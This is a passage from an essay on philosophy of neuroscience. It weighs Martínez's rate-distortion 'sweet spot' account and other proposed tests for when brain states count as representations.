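Anderson and Champion see two options for neuroscience. It can use "representation" less broadly, but this may open a gap with psychology, and "the cortex represents edges" would no longer support conclusions about what the animal thinks it sees. Or it can keep the broad, psychological sense and deny that the states found in neural networks and the brain are representations in that sense, in which case neuroscientists would have to rewrite many of their textbooks.

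### The sweet spot

None of these tests involves efficiency. Martínez makes the strongest claim for it in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*. He argues that, in an important family of cases, a signal is a representation because it belongs to a particular kind of efficient code. His model is loosely based on vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

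Suppose an animal's surroundings can contain two kinds of predator. Each has five yes-or-no properties that tend to occur together, such as spots, a tail and a growl. One property in each group is present half the time, and each of the other four matches it 95 per cent of the time. The ten properties have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. The animal has to pass what it senses to the parts of its brain that control behaviour. Distortion is the share of the ten properties that those parts get wrong.

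Two bits are enough to signal the ten properties with an error rate of only 4 per cent. The encoder sets the first bit to 1 if at least three of the first five properties are present, and sets the second bit by the same rule for the other five. The decoder takes a 1 to mean that all five are present and a 0 to mean that none are. The table compares this world with one in which the ten properties are unrelated, assuming the best codes for long sequences.

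| | Two groups of five | Ten unrelated properties |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no signal | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong with two bits | 4% | 24% |
| Bits needed to be wrong only 4% of the time | 2 | 7.6 |
| Bits needed for an exact record | 4.3 | 10 |

In the world with two groups, the first two bits remove 46 percentage points of error, or 23 points each. The other 2.3 bits remove the last 4 points, less than 2 points per bit. Martínez calls the place on a rate-distortion curve where extra bits suddenly become much less useful a sweet spot. A coin toss has no sweet spot, because its curve changes gradually all the way to an exact record.

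Martínez proposes two conditions for a signal to be a representation. The curve for the task must have a sweet spot, and the signal must belong to a code that operates near it. He finds it natural to describe the two-bit code in representational terms because its first bit responds to many different sets of symptoms of one predator, and the rest of the system then behaves as if a typical example were present.

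Whether a sweet spot exists also depends on what the animal does with the information. If all that ever matters is whether the animal in the grass has spots, only errors about spots count, and the problem is as simple as a coin toss. An animal that uses a tree for both fruit and shelter, however, needs information about several of the tree's properties. The female cricket's signal only steers her towards a song, so it would probably fail this condition.

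The forager's eight-state summary may fail this test too, even though it uses far less memory than the full table. If the three cues that matter are independent, the curve is as smooth as it would be for three coins. On Martínez's account, even a large saving in memory is not enough to make a summary a representation. The world must also contain clusters of related properties, and the animal must have a use for more than one property in a cluster.

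Martínez intends the condition about operating near the sweet spot to rule out signals that copy a single cue. If each bit copies one of the four dependent properties in its group, an exact calculation shows the error rate rising from 3.99 per cent with the majority vote to about 6.7 per cent (Martínez says it doubles). But if each bit copies the one property that the other four follow, the error rate is 4.00 per cent. This code is a pair of simple detectors, yet it operates almost exactly at the sweet spot. A signal that copies a single cue can therefore meet the condition whenever that cue is a good enough sign of the rest.

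### Signals that exist to carry information

Martínez (2025), in *The information-processing perspective on representation*, instead treats efficiency as evidence that a signal is a representation, meaning that its function is to transmit information. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, because nothing shaped it to do so. Sending information through a narrow or noisy channel is a difficult engineering problem, so if a brain signal does this efficiently, evolution or learning has probably adapted it for that purpose.

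Martínez adds a third quantity to rate and distortion, the complexity of the encoder and decoder. A signal can be short and accurate but require complex machinery to produce or use. For each task there is a set of best compromises, where none of the three quantities can be reduced without increasing another. He calls this set the representational surface.

Extra neurons might be worthwhile because they can reduce the complexity of later computations. Suppose someone has to decide whether a street scene contains a car. Later areas of the visual cortex can put the information from the eye into a format from which a simple weighted sum gives the answer, although they can't add to that information. Neuroscientists often say that the car is "explicitly represented" at that stage.

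Noise is another reason a signal may take up more space than its content requires. Suppose a nerve pathway flips one bit in ten. If the brain sends every bit three times and goes with the majority, the received bit is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. This triples the signal's length, but one would expect such repetition in a system built to transmit messages reliably.

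Martínez also cites a 2015 study by Stephanie Palmer and colleagues of the cells that carry signals out of the eye. The cells kept nearly as much information about the future as was possible given how much they kept about the past. Palmer and colleagues took this as evidence that the cells represent the future, partly because the cells' known response properties did not explain the result.

On this account, the dispute between Brooks and his critics is at least partly empirical. Martínez reads the anti-representationalists as betting that, for many everyday tasks, very simple processing is enough to turn the available information into good behaviour. The fielder's rule for catching a ball supports that bet for one task. Researchers would have to test it separately for each of the others.

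### Efficient relays and clumsy representations

According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, any system is efficient by some measure of distortion. Suppose a thermostat is stuck on "cold". If missing a cold night is the only error that counts, the thermostat makes no errors and uses no bits, so it is perfectly efficient. Calling it broken requires knowing what it is for. Martínez accepts this and relies on biological function to determine which measure applies. Showing that a state is a representation therefore takes both efficiency and facts about function, which researchers have to establish separately.

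Some systems that seem to be relays may be efficient even by a measure taken from biology. Insulin carries the effects of high blood sugar from the pancreas to the muscles and liver, and evolution has shaped it for that. If its release proved to be a nearly optimal compromise between accuracy and resource use, the 2025 argument would support calling it a representation, the conclusion the beta-cell example was meant to rule out.

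The genetic code is a real example. Each of the 64 possible groups of three DNA letters specifies one of 20 amino acids or the end of a protein. Many single-letter errors leave the amino acid unchanged or substitute a similar one. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst calculated in 1998 that only about one in a million randomly generated codes would limit the damage from such errors better. Philosophers still disagree about whether a group of three letters represents an amino acid. By Ward's test, the group is a trigger because it always leads to the same step.

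Representations can also be clumsy. The year 1888 takes 13 letters in Roman numerals, MDCCCLXXXVIII, but they represent the year as well as the four digits do. A piece of driftwood that a hiker uses as a map is still a map, even though it is bulky and imprecise.

Internal states can also be inefficient. People who learned to classify cartoon amoebas seemed to rely on one leg at a time, and so did much worse than they could have. But if one of them looked at an amoeba and thought "that's a lorifen", the thought could be true or false, however badly they had used the evidence. If a representation strictly had to operate near the best possible code, this thought would not count as one.

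The 2025 version allows two replies. The participants may have been close to the best compromise between accuracy and complexity, since looking at one leg requires very little processing. They may also have had representations without being efficient, since this version treats efficiency only as evidence of representation. But the first reply makes the efficiency test hard to fail. Nobody has settled how much accuracy a given reduction in complexity is worth to a brain, and Martínez admits that formal measures of complexity are difficult to apply to cognition. Without independent measurements, a researcher could describe almost any mistake as a sensible way to reduce complexity.

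### What the word explains

Another way to decide is to ask what scientists gain by calling a state a representation. Shea's example is a rat that returns to food in a maze. Accurate states for its own position and the food's location would explain how the rat can succeed from many starting points and along many routes. If one of those states is wrong, the rat should go to a particular wrong place. A list of muscle movements and their causes would cover each journey but leave out what the successful ones have in common.

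Errors should also spread in a predictable way. Suppose a brain works out how an object is moving by first registering the colour of each small patch, then grouping patches of the same colour, and then combining the motions within a group. A mistake about colour should then cause a mistake about motion. If processing runs in one direction only, a mistake at the last stage should not affect how the colours are registered. Researchers can test such predictions by altering the activity at one stage and checking whether the others change.

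The philosopher Rosa Cao takes a more pragmatist view. In Robins and De Brigard's account of it, whether the brain contains representations depends on the role they play in particular research projects. She still requires researchers to be able to find the same state again, show that changing it changes what the system does, and check that the system itself uses the information they have extracted. Andrew Richmond also starts from what talk of representation does for neuroscientists, but defends a realist account of the explanations it provides.

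Ramsey thinks that older theories, in which the mind works on symbols that form part of an internal model, meet the job-description challenge. He thinks most of the states that neuroscientists and builders of neural networks call representations do not, and that the word is left over from the older theories. If he is right, parts of cognitive science have moved closer to behaviourism without researchers noticing. He still regards it as an open empirical question whether brains have representations. The philosopher Luis Favela reaches a related position from the study of dynamical systems. According to Robins and De Brigard, he observes that a growing number of research programmes, for instance on the control of movement, no longer need the concept.

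Neuroscientists often use both vocabularies. Poldrack describes a 2013 study in which Valerio Mante and colleagues trained monkeys to judge either the motion or the colour of a display, depending on a cue. Single prefrontal neurons responded to a mixture of things, but the activity of the whole population varied along different directions for different aspects of the task. Mante and colleagues called these "separable representations" and explained the monkeys' choices by how the activity changed over time.

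An intervention could show whether saying the activity represents colour adds anything to calling it a relay. If researchers pushed the activity along the colour direction and the monkey chose as if the display had a different colour, but only when its task was to judge colour, it would be hard to describe the result without saying what the activity was about. If the push just made one response more likely whatever the task, calling the activity a relay would be enough.
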